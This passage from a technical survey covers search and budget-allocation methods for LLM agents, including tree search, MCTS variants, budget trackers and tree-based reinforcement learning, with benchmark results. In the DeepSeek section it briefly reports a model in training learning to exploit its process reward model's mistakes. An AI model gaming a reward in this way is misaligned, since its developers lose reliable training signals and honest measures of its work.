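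To measure the loss, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use the true test scores. Using them throughout the search raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for MCTS, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, 15 for the greedy agent and 16.6 for AIDE. Using them only to choose the final script raised it by 9 to 11.6 points, which recovered the whole loss for MCTS and the evolutionary agent. These two agents had often found a script that would have won a medal but submitted a different one.

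Taking the three scripts with the best validation scores, and counting the one that did best on the test data, added about ten points. No agent can use the test scores in practice, but better final selection could still have added much more than the two points gained by replacing greedy search with MCTS.

Medal rates have risen a lot since then. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports a medal rate of 70.22% on all 75 competitions, also within 24 hours. Its agent saves its whole workspace, including trained models, whenever it has a new result. After each stretch of work, it chooses whether to continue from the current workspace or an older one, and whether to change direction. On the 22-competition set, removing this mechanism lowered the medal rate from 80.3% to 66.7%.

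This is some of the best evidence that returning to earlier work helps a strong agent. But the mechanism also rebuilds the model's context before each new stretch of work, which may explain part of the drop. In a smaller experiment that isolated the agent's choice of option, the Huawei team went back to seven decisions in one competition and ran all four options from the same saved state, three times each. The agent's original choice had the best or tied-for-best average result in five of the seven cases.

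### FML-bench

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most controlled comparison of search strategies for research agents. Six agents worked on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making an image classifier reveal less about its training data. Each agent attempted each task three times, for 324 runs in total. All six agents used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same software for running experiments, and each run had 100 steps. A step is one execution of the validation program, so an agent can call the model any number of times between steps.

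The score is the improvement on the test data as a fraction of the possible range:

(p_agent − p_baseline) / |p_best − p_worst|

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% scores 0.10, and a result below the baseline scores 0. An agent's win rate is the share of its task-by-task comparisons with the other agents that it won outright. The table includes a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which Zou and colleagues built after seeing the first results.

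| Agent | Strategy | Mean score | Win rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% | – |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 56.2% | 1.43 million |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 56.2% | 1.74 million |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search with repairs | 0.178 | 49.4% | 1.74 million |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 52.8% | 0.93 million |
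| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, no branching | 0.132 | 40.4% | 2.29 million |
| AIRA | MCTS with UCT | 0.132 | 28.4% | 1.08 million |

Autoresearch has the simplest strategy. It keeps one program, makes a change, and discards the change unless the validation score improves. The AI Scientist v2 divides its steps among four stages, from a basic version to final refinements, and always expands the best node in the current stage. It also keeps a journal of what has worked and failed. The AI Scientist v2 finished slightly ahead, but only because of one task, in which the agent has to make a language model forget certain facts. Without that task, Autoresearch would lead by 0.150 to 0.149.

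AIRA, the MCTS agent from AIRA-dojo, tied for the lowest mean score and had by far the lowest win rate. About half of the gap between its mean and Autoresearch's comes from the training-data privacy task, where AIRA scored 0.011 and Autoresearch scored 0.575. The step limit may also have hurt AIRA's results. If it tried five children per expansion, as in AIRA-dojo, 100 steps would allow only 20 expansions, leaving UCT little opportunity to use its averages to guide the search.

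### Dense and sparse opportunities

Zou and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on how easily a task yields improvements. When many small changes help, a greedy agent collects one gain after another without using steps to explore elsewhere. But if most changes fail, the agent gets stuck because it discards every change that doesn't help immediately, including any that could have led to something better.

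They estimated the density of each task from the runs:

φ = Σ imp_k / Σ (d_k / d_max)

Both sums cover only the steps k that beat the baseline. Here imp_k is the improvement over the baseline, d_k is how far the code has moved from the original, and d_max is the farthest it moved in that run. If two steps beat the baseline, one by 0.1 at half the maximum distance and one by 0.2 at the full distance, then φ = (0.1 + 0.2) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.2. The median density was 0.1315, and Zou and colleagues called the nine tasks above it dense and the nine below it sparse.

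Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks, with a mean of 0.349, but sixth of seven on the sparse ones, with 0.035. On the sparse tasks, AdaptiveSearch scored 0.071, The AI Scientist v2 0.067 and OpenEvolve 0.062.

The reversal fits the explanation, but φ is a poor test of it. The formula ignores failed steps, so it measures how large the successful changes were, not how often changes succeeded. A task where one change in 100 brings a huge gain would count as dense. φ also tends to be higher for tasks with more room for improvement. One of the sparse tasks started from an accuracy of 86.3%, so no agent could have scored above 0.137 on it.

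AdaptiveSearch tests the idea more directly. It begins exactly like Autoresearch. If the score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it switches permanently to alternating among up to three branches that start from its best programs so far. Each branch must begin with a different kind of method, not just different settings.

AdaptiveSearch scored highest overall and was in the top two on both dense and sparse tasks. But its lead of 0.015 is small, given that each task had only three runs and results varied widely. On one task, The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339. AdaptiveSearch also had an advantage that it would not have on a new task. To decide when a branch had stayed too close to the original code, it used the greatest distance that any agent had reached on that task in the 324 main runs.

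Token use had almost no relationship with the final score (rank correlation −0.005, on a scale from −1 to 1). The AI Scientist v1 used the most tokens and tied for last on mean score. Every run had the same 100 steps, so this shows that thinking more between experiments did not reliably lead to better ones. It does not show that a larger budget is useless.

The number of distinct kinds of program an agent tried did not predict its score either (correlation 0.012). *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, had concluded from eight tasks that agents that explored more broadly did better. In the larger study, agents that beat the baseline sooner tended to finish with higher scores (correlation −0.291 between the step of the first improvement and the final score).

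### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of a search strategy, the competing agents need the same model, tools and feedback, and the same total spending.

A newer model alone can produce a gain about as large as those that papers credit to search. In the results that *ScienceFlow* lists, the MLEvolve agent rose from 61.3% to 65.3% on MLE-bench when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro. ScienceFlow leads MLEvolve by 4.9 points, but it uses a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

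Tools can matter as much, as AIDE's ten-point rise in AIRA-dojo showed. On ML-Tool-Bench, too, the agent that beat every tree-search planner could write its own code, while the planners could not. FML-bench controls for this difference by giving every agent the same editor. To do this, Zou and colleagues had to remove the agents' own editors and some other components, so the results reflect the search strategies and may understate how well the complete products perform.

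Equal feedback means that no method gets oracle feedback unless all of them do, and ideally none does. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared several ways of improving a ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reflexion scored highest on HotpotQA, at 46.0% versus 38.3% for a single run, but it stopped retrying as soon as its answer matched the reference answer. Simhadri warns that both its accuracy and its cost would be worse in real use.

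Total resource use has to include failed branches, the evaluator, the final selection and any hardware. ScienceFlow used up to two GPUs per competition. The Huawei team estimates that with one GPU it would have won medals in 63.6% of attempts, below MLEvolve's 65.3%. Counting only steps can instead favor the simpler strategy. In FML-bench, the greedy Autoresearch tied with a tree search but used about 20% more tokens.

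Repeated sampling has to meet the same standard, since it is simple but can use many tokens. In Simhadri's tests, a majority vote over three runs used about three times as many tokens as one run. It raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.4% on HotpotQA, but only from 62.2% to 63.3% on FEVER, a fact-checking test. On GSM8K, where the agent barely needs tools, having the model review and correct a single finished run raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% with 28% more tokens, while the vote reached only 79.2%.

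## How can a search make better use of a fixed budget?

An agent's designer often knows the budget in advance, for example 20 web searches per question or 100 test runs per program. The search then has to divide it among branches. UCT, the selection rule in LATS, does this badly when the budget is small.

UCT's formula contains the number of trials so far but not the number remaining, so it makes the same choice whether the budget is large or small. Suppose a node has five children and the search has tried each of them once. The best scored 0.9 and the runner-up 0.4. The sixth trial goes to the best child and scores 0.9 again. With the usual weight of √2, the best child's UCT score is now 0.9 + 1.34 = 2.24, and the runner-up's is 0.4 + 1.89 = 2.29. The seventh trial therefore goes to the runner-up, even though it scored less than half as well. That trial is a tiny part of the budget if the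 search has thousands left, but a tenth of it if the search has only ten in total.

Changing the weight on the exploration bonus does not help much. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) varied it between 1 and 2 in a search for correct programs, and the share of problems solved stayed between 44.3% and 45.6%. They attribute part of the problem to standard MCTS giving a node its full set of children before going deeper, regardless of the node's score. The scores in many tasks are also close together, so the bonus outweighs the differences between them.

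### BAVT: selecting by the share of the budget left

BAVT (Budget-Aware Value Tree) includes the remaining budget in its selection rule. Li, Deng and colleagues designed it for questions that require several searches (*Spend Less, Reason Better*, March 2026). The same language model proposes the next action and then, with a different prompt, evaluates the result.

The evaluator scores progress instead of rating the whole state. It estimates how much the latest action added, Δ, and the program adds this to the parent's value:

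V(n′) = Φ(V(n) + Δ)

The function Φ keeps the value within a fixed range. Li and colleagues score each state relative to the previous one because models tend to give their own work high absolute scores. For example, a search that finds a film's director might raise the value from 0.5 to 0.7. If the agent then runs almost the same search again, it learns nothing new, so the value stays at 0.7 or falls. The program searches deeper when the value rises and tries a different kind of action when it doesn't. Once the value passes a set threshold, the model writes an answer.

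To choose the next node, the program draws one at random, with probabilities in proportion to

V(n)^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget left. If the agent has used up more of its tokens than of its tool calls, r is the share of tokens, and vice versa. The table shows how the choice between two nodes with values of 0.8 and 0.4 changes as the budget runs down.

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the better node |
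|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

The shift is much slower when the values are close. With values of 0.8 and 0.7, the better node's chance rises only from 53% at full budget to 63% at a quarter of the budget.

BAVT keeps searching after it finds its first answer, until it has used the whole budget. From then on, it averages each node's value with those of its children, and at the end it returns the answer with the highest value. If the tool calls run out before it has any answer, the model has to write one from the best unfinished node.

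Li and colleagues compared BAVT with parallel sampling, which ran as many complete attempts as the budget allowed and took a majority vote. They used four sets of questions, including HotpotQA, and measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B and five tool calls, BAVT averaged 0.338 and parallel sampling averaged 0.194. Parallel sampling needed 20 calls to reach 0.334. With Qwen3-30B, a model that does not reason at length before answering, parallel sampling barely improved, from 0.289 with five calls to 0.293 with 20, because the model kept repeating the same mistakes. BAVT scored 0.386 with five calls.

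The baseline was at a disadvantage at the smallest budget because it votes only among completed attempts. An attempt that runs out of tool calls or tokens contributes nothing, while BAVT always gets an answer from the model. This may explain part of the gap between 0.194 and 0.338. The budget also counts only tool calls and the tokens the model writes. BAVT's evaluator has to read the history at every step, so the saving would probably be less than fourfold if the tokens it reads were counted too.

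An ablation with GPT-OSS-20B and ten tool calls separated the parts of the method.

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 0.268 |
| Tree alone, choosing nodes at random | 0.215 |
| Tree with the evaluator | 0.309 |
| Full method | 0.388 |

Tree search without an evaluator did worse than using no tree, because it spread ten calls over branches that it never finished. The budget rule helped nearly as much as the evaluator, but its effect varied between question sets. It raised the score from 0.265 to 0.413 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 0.158 to 0.186 on MuSiQue. The version without the budget rule chose nodes in proportion to their values throughout, so the full method was greedier from the second step on. The ablation didn't include plain best-first search, which is greedy from the start, so it can't show whether becoming greedier gradually works better than being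 greedy throughout.

Li and colleagues also prove that BAVT will reach an answer with any required probability, given a large enough budget. The proof assumes that at least one path exists on which every step raises the value by some minimum amount. It also assumes limits on the number of candidate nodes, on their values and on the exponent. The probability of choosing the next node on the good path then never falls below some p_min, and the search needs at most

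M = (1 / p_min) · (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε))

expansions, where K is the number of steps on the path and ε is the permitted chance of failure. Take a path of four steps, ten candidates with values between 0.4 and 0.8, an exponent of at most 4 and a 5% chance of failure. The formula gives about 2,400 expansions, far more than the 20 tool calls in the largest test. The theorem also promises only an answer, which may be wrong.

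### ReSCALE: eliminating candidates in rounds

With a larger budget, a search can fail in the opposite way. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) studied a search modeled on AlphaZero, in which each action is one line of written reasoning. AlphaZero's exploration bonus shrinks faster than UCT's as a branch is visited more. At large budgets, the search put most of its trials into a few candidates. It also favored the most-visited candidate when choosing the next line, so it passed over alternatives that might have been better. Its accuracy fell as the budget grew.

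The ReSCALE method makes two changes at the root of the search tree. The first determines which candidates enter the search. The program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing candidates according to their probability without drawing any twice.

The second change, Sequential Halving, divides the budget into rounds of equal size and eliminates the worse half of the candidates after each round. With 24 trials and eight candidates, there are three rounds of eight trials. Each of the eight candidates gets one trial, then each of the best four gets two, and each of the last two gets four. Every candidate is therefore tested at least once, and the last two get seven trials each. The total budget must be set before the search starts, because the size of each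 round depends on it.

Below the root, ReSCALE gives each untried branch a provisional value that mixes the evaluator's estimate with the results of the branch's siblings. If the evaluator gives an untried branch 0.9, but four visits to its siblings have averaged 0.4, the provisional value is (0.9 + 4 · 0.4) / 5 = 0.5. An inflated estimate therefore loses most of its influence once the search has visited the siblings a few times.

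The tests used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. Ugadiarov and colleagues had trained it for each task, along with an evaluator.

| Budget | GSM8K: AlphaZero-style | GSM8K: ReSCALE | Game of 24: AlphaZero-style | Game of 24: ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

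ReSCALE eliminated the decline, but the extra computation improved accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, going from the medium budget (6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem) to the large one (16,000 to 18,000) added half a percentage point. At the small budget, ReSCALE was slightly behind on both tests. In a separate experiment with 50 trials, ReSCALE's accuracy on GSM8K was 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered it by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

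### AB-MCTS: a new attempt or a refinement?

When each node is a complete program or answer, the search must instead choose between generating a new attempt and improving an existing one. Parallel sampling only generates new attempts, while iterative correction only improves existing ones. Standard MCTS does both, but with a fixed number of children per node. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, argue that this limit wastes a language model's ability to keep producing new answers from the same prompt.

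AB-MCTS (Adaptive Branching MCTS) does not limit how many children a node can have. At every node, the search can either create a new child or follow an existing one. For each of these options, the program estimates a probability distribution over the score it will produce. It then draws one random score from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw, a technique called Thompson sampling.

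Suppose a program passes seven of ten tests and its first two revisions pass seven and eight, while three fresh attempts pass two, nine and three. Another revision will probably pass seven or eight, but another fresh attempt could pass almost any number. If the search draws a possible score for each option from its estimated distribution and picks the option with the higher score, it will usually choose the revision and sometimes the fresh attempt. As results come in, the distributions narrow and the choice becomes more predictable. Some risk is sensible because the search returns only its best program, so a failed attempt uses one trial but doesn't make the result worse.

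Misaki and colleagues report that AB-MCTS beat both repeated sampling and standard MCTS at equal budgets on programming and machine-learning tasks, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Fang and Wang later found no such advantage when they ran AB-MCTS with Claude Sonnet 4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, with 128 attempts per problem. AB-MCTS solved 17.1% of the hard problems, and standard MCTS solved 18.1%.

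### ExTS: buying information

Fang and Wang's own method, ExTS, from August 2026, is designed to add a new branch only when the information it could provide justifies using part of the budget. At each node, the program considers a hypothetical new child, the "virtual child", and estimates its value by drawing at random from the results already obtained below that node. It then adds an exploration bonus, calculated as if the virtual child had received an average number of visits. If the total is higher than that of the best real child, the program creates the new branch. Otherwise, it moves down to the best real child and repeats the comparison there.

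Two further rules restrict branching. A node other than the root can have a second child only if its score is above the bottom quarter of all scores in the tree, and it can exceed the initial limit on children only if its score is in the top quarter.

ExTS also stretches the scores to make differences visible. It first rescales them so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest 1, then applies

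φ(r) = (e^(r/T) − 1) / (e^(1/T) − 1)

With T = 0.5, scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 become 0, 0.27 and 1. The program multiplies each result by a factor that falls when many attempts below the node have produced nothing valid.

Fang and Wang used the same settings for every task, while each competing method had settings tuned for its own.

| What the search improves | Best earlier search tested | ExTS |
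|---|---|---|
| Prompt for answering HotpotQA questions | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| Prompt for checking facts (HoVeR) | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Programs for hard LiveCodeBench problems | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| Molecular structures deduced from spectra | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| Agent workflow for reading comprehension (DROP) | 87.9 | 91.0 |

The last row gives F1 scores, which measure how much an answer overlaps with the reference. On that task, ExTS also cut the cost from $26.09 to $15.26. A chain that always revised its latest workflow scored 89.3. It cost $36.70 because the model had to read an increasingly long history.

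Most of the other gains are small. On all 182 LiveCodeBench problems, ExTS solved 46.2% and standard MCTS 45.6%, a difference of about one problem. The large gain on HotpotQA depends on the exploration bonus. ExTS normally uses one that shrinks quickly, like AlphaZero's. With UCT's bonus, it scored 58.4%, no better than the earlier method. On HoVeR, UCT's bonus was slightly better (51.3%). New prompts on that task kept changing the range of scores, which reshuffled the ranking of the old ones, and the search benefited from exploring alternatives for longer.

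Fang and Wang suggest doing a short pilot run to measure how often attempts fail and how much the scores vary, then adjusting one or two settings. This raised the HotpotQA score to 66.0% and the HoVeR score to 51.7%. On a new task, however, the pilot run would use part of the budget.

### Spending less where the proposals agree

The methods so far use scores to decide where to search. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, do the same but use the variety of the model's proposals to decide how many branches to open. They found that most continuations from the same partial solution were nearly identical in meaning, and that when the next steps resembled each other, so did everything that followed. A search can therefore use the similarity of the next steps to predict that a branch will be repetitive before exploring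 it.

The program represents each proposed step as a list of numbers, e, taken from the model's internal activity, and averages the differences over all pairs:

U = average of [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

If three proposals have pairwise similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, then U = 0.03. The program rescales U relative to the other states in the search and compares it with a threshold. If U is below the threshold, the program keeps only the two highest-scoring proposals and later gives each two children instead of four. Otherwise, it keeps all the proposals.

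The table shows the effect on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Search and model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, Llama 3.1 8B | 11,900 | 8,270 | 57.0% | 56.4% |
| Beam search, GPT-4o | 37,980 | 22,760 | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| MCTS, Llama 3.1 8B | 21,650 | 11,020 | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| MCTS, Qwen3-32B | 134,470 | 14,120 | 88.0% | 89.0% |

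The paper's headline saving of up to 90% comes from the last row. It is so high largely because the baseline was wasteful, using the model's confidence in its own words as the evaluator. With a trained evaluator, the same search needed only 27,810 tokens before the method was applied, and the method saved 35%. Savings of a quarter to a half are more typical of the paper's results.

The method assumes that steps with similar wording leave the model about equally uncertain of the final answer. This is plausible in mathematics but riskier for an agent, since "delete draft.txt" and "delete data.txt" are worded almost identically but delete different files. Agreement between proposed steps also doesn't prove that they are correct. If the model proposes the same wrong step four times, the method uses less of the budget just when the search needs an alternative. More samples from the same model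 probably wouldn't supply one, though, and SYMPHONY's mixture of different models is a better remedy. Huang and colleagues leave agent planning to future work.

### Telling the agent what it has left

The simplest change is to tell the agent its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a ReAct agent makes poor use of a larger budget. The tests ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers take persistent searching to find. Allowed 100 uses each of a search tool and a page reader, the agent stopped after an average of 14 searches and one or two pages, because it concluded that it had finished or was stuck.

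Budget Tracker adds a short note after each tool result with the number of times the agent has used each tool and the number of uses left.

| Agent | Uses allowed per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of ten tool uses, the agent matched the result of a limit ten times as high at about two-thirds of the cost. It still cost more than ReAct with ten uses. These costs include both tokens and tool charges.

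BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling) builds a larger system around this note. The agent first sorts the clues in the question into those that can generate candidate answers and those that can only check them. It keeps a branching checklist of what it has tried, so it does not repeat failed searches. When the agent proposes an answer, the model checks it against each clue and decides whether to accept it, continue the same line of search or switch to another, depending partly on the remaining budget. A summary then replaces the full history, so later calls cost less. After the budget runs out, a model picks the best of the accepted answers.

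With 100 uses per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, almost twice ReAct's 12.6%. Adding only the tracker raised ReAct to 14.6%. Planning and checking raised this to 18.7% when the agent stopped at its first accepted answer. The other 5.9 points, about half of the total improvement, came from starting new attempts with the remaining budget, which ReAct had left unused. But in a test on 200 of the questions, Liu and colleagues let parallel sampling use up its budget too, and BATS still did better at every budget they tried.

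The plan in BATS has branches, but the program never returns the agent to an earlier state, so BATS is not a tree search in the sense that LATS is. In *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar framework called CATS, which divides the budget between continuing one attempt and running several. They also report higher accuracy at lower cost, but several of them worked on BATS too, so this is not independent confirmation.

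### Cheap searches and cheap plans

A search can stay within its own budget and still produce an expensive plan. An agent with $500 to book a trip succeeds if it finds a $490 itinerary, even when a $350 one exists. Researchers have tested a version of MCTS that tracks the money left for the plan and stops extending the plan when the money runs out. They found that more search did not reliably yield cheaper plans. If the evaluator gives the $490 and $350 itineraries full marks for staying within the limit, extra trials don't steer the search towards the lower price. A designer who wants a cheap plan has to make the score rise as the price falls.

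### Short tests and long tasks

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from short tasks, or from tasks in which each node is already a complete solution.

| Method | Test tasks | Length |
|---|---|---|
| BAVT | Factual questions | 5 to 20 tool calls in total |
| ReSCALE | School mathematics, Game of 24 | A few lines of reasoning, no tools |
| AB-MCTS | Programming, machine learning | Repeated revisions of whole programs |
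| ExTS | Prompts, programs, molecules, workflows | 16 to 128 attempts at whole solutions |
| Uncertainty-based allocation | Mathematics, general questions, Blocksworld | Written reasoning steps, no tools |
| BATS | Web research | Up to 100 uses of each of two tools |

Only BATS was tested on long sequences of tool calls, but just 0.8% of the BrowseComp questions needed a tool more than 50 times in a single run. Hierarchical MCTS has handled plans of 20 or more calls, but its UCT-style rule doesn't account for the remaining budget.

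BAVT's selection rule may need changes to work on longer tasks, because the number of candidate nodes grows with the search. Suppose one node scores 0.8 and 49 others score 0.4. With half the budget left, the rule chooses the best node only 7.5% of the time. With a quarter left, it does so 25% of the time, but by then an agent with a budget of 200 tool calls would have used 150. Keeping only the ten best candidates would raise the chance at that point to 64%, but the search would lose any good branch that had started with a low score.

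## Do models trained to reason still gain from a separate search procedure?

Tree of Thoughts beat chain-of-thought prompting by a wide margin in 2023, but the chains in that comparison went from the first line to the answer without backtracking. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write long answers in which they try an idea, check it and often drop it, so they already do part of what a separate search program would do.

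### Searching within one answer

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek explains how it trained such a model with reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely if it leads to a reward. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked the final results. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compared each answer's reward r_i with the rewards of the whole group:

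A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage, A, of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of good reasoning and no reward for backtracking. It learned to check its work and look for alternatives anyway, presumably because answers produced this way were right more often. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

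Given 4, 9, 10 and 13 in the Game of 24, such a model might add 13 and 9, find that 22, 4 and 10 cannot make 24, and go back to try 13 − 9. This resembles depth-first search, but no program stores the states. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *TreeFlex* that when a model writes its search as one text, it can return to an earlier state only by writing that state again. The failed attempt also stays in the context, where it can help the model choose its next idea. But the model has to try its ideas one after another, and nothing makes it turn back if it fails to detect a mistake.

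DeepSeek found that its final model, R1, sometimes got stuck on a wrong line of reasoning, and that making separate attempts helped. A majority vote raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems. Voting helped GPT-4o, which rarely backtracks, less, raising its accuracy from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts per problem. Training a model to reason therefore helped far more than voting did, but voting still improved the trained model. DeepSeek suggests that MCTS could also complement R1's reasoning, but gives a figure only for voting.

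R1 also reasons longer on harder problems without a separate rule telling it to. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. An external search that uses the same amount of computation on every question may therefore waste much of it on easy ones. Wei and colleagues warn that strong models already tend to overthink simple questions, and that search increases the computation this takes.

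All of this reasoning happens in text. In the Game of 24, the text fully describes each state, so the model can work out the result of any move. A shopping agent, however, can reason for 20,000 tokens about opening a product page and still not know the price. Reasoning can help it choose which page to open and notice that a result looks wrong, but it still has to carry out two actions to compare their real results.

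### DeepSeek's attempt to use MCTS

DeepSeek also tried to build a reasoning model with MCTS, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The model divided its answers into marked reasoning steps, and a trained evaluator, or value model, guided the search through them. DeepSeek then trained both models on the questions and the answers the search found. It planned to repeat this cycle so that better models would improve the search, which would in turn produce better training data.

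The cycle did not work well at scale, for two reasons. First, a model can continue a text in exponentially more ways than a chess player can move. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model then tended to get stuck on answers that were better only than their close neighbors. Second, AlphaGo's progress had depended on a value model that kept improving, but DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge small steps accurately. Because the value model guided every step, its mistakes affected everything the search produced.

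DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of an answer. It was hard to define a step, and harder to tell whether an unfinished one was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Checking only the final answer avoided all three problems.

DeepSeek published no scores, budgets or ablations for the MCTS experiment, so readers cannot tell how close it came to working. The company says that its failures do not prove the approach impossible, and concludes that MCTS can improve answers at inference time if a good value model already exists. The failed experiment tried to improve a model repeatedly by training it on its own searches.

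The experiment involved written reasoning, not an agent acting in an environment. An agent's actions divide its work into natural steps, and each action returns new information, unlike a step of written reasoning. The first problem may therefore be less severe for agents. The second is probably just as severe, since an evaluator must still judge unfinished work.

Research on MCTS for training reasoning models continued after that attempt. *DeepSearch* (2025) divides the text by length instead of by meaning. Each node adds at most 256 tokens and the whole answer can have 16,384, so the tree is at most about 64 levels deep. In tests of lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance. Longer pieces left fewer places to branch and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

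### Branching during training

A designer can also use tree search to train an agent, then run the agent without it. Wei and colleagues explain that a reward used during search affects only the current task, while a reward used during training changes the model permanently. If search adds 50 cents to the cost of each task and training costs $5,000, the training pays for itself after 10,000 tasks, provided the trained agent does as well as the searching one.

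Trees are useful for training because they help identify which step made the difference. When an agent fails after 15 actions, you can't tell from the final result which action was wrong. But if two runs share their first ten actions and only one succeeds, the cause is more likely to be a later action.

*Agent Q* (2024), by researchers at the startup MultiOn and Stanford University, used this idea with MCTS. At each node, the agent proposes several actions and a language model ranks them. The program scores each action by combining its rank with the average result the search obtained from it. If two actions from the same node have clearly different scores, they become a training pair for direct preference optimization.

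On WebShop, the untrained agent succeeded in 28.6% of tasks. Using MCTS during the tasks raised this to 48.4%, and training the agent as well raised it only to 50.5%. On the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, by contrast, most of the improvement came from training. Without search, Llama 3 70B made 18.6% of bookings correctly before training and 81.7% after it. Training on preferences between whole runs had reached 71.8%, which suggests that comparing individual steps helped. Adding search to the trained agent raised the rate to 95.4%. GPT-4V judged these bookings, so the figures depend on its accuracy. Training also does not remove the risks of search, because the agent has to explore a website to collect the training data.

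MCTS runs its trials one after another, which makes it slow for reinforcement learning, where the program needs many runs at once. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler tree in their method, Tree-GRPO. The agent first makes M complete runs in parallel. The program then picks N random steps in each run, and the agent continues from each of them to a new ending. It can repeat this L times. The number of runs is

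M · (L · N + 1)

A fork starts halfway through a run on average, so it costs about half as much as a complete run. If a complete run costs B, the total is about

M · B + M · L · N · B/2

(The paper's formula omits the second M, but its budgets match this version.) With M = 2, N = 2 and L = 1, the program gets six runs on a budget for four, or 1.5 times as many.

The method calculates each run's advantage twice, once within its own tree and once across all the trees for the same question, and adds the two. Suppose three runs share their first two searches, then split, and only one finds the right answer. Within the tree, the successful run has an advantage of 1.41 and each of the others has −0.71. All three runs include the shared searches, so the three advantages cancel out on those searches if the runs are equally long. The comparison within the tree therefore affects only the steps after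 the split. The comparison across trees can still make the shared searches more or less likely.

Ji and colleagues show that the comparison within a tree is closely related to preference training. If every continuation either succeeds or fails, both methods change the model in the direction

w · [∇ log p(success) − ∇ log p(failure)]

and differ only in the weight w. In Tree-GRPO, w = p(success) · p(failure). It is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and 0.05 when success is 95% likely, so the model learns most from forks where the outcome is uncertain.

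The table shows how well Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, answered questions that require several facts. The training budget is the number of complete runs per question that would use the same number of tokens and tool calls. The last column is for the best tree shape Ji and colleagues tried.

| Training budget | Trained on separate runs | Trained on trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
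| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

A tree with a budget of four did better than separate runs with a budget of 16. Only part of the advantage came from having more runs. At a budget of four, the extra runs alone gave 33.8%, two points more than separate runs, and adding the comparison within each tree brought another three points. But with so few branches, the model collapsed when trained on that comparison alone.

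The gains were smaller for larger models. With 14 billion parameters, Tree-GRPO scored 45.3%, compared with 41.8% for GRPO and 44.2% for GSPO, a newer method that also uses separate runs. On the much harder BrowseComp, the same model scored 1.2 out of 100 before training, 2.4 after GRPO and 2.6 after Tree-GRPO. Ji and colleagues attribute these small gains to a lack of suitably difficult training questions. Their agents used only a search engine, whereas an agent that edits files or fills in forms would need checkpoints during training too.

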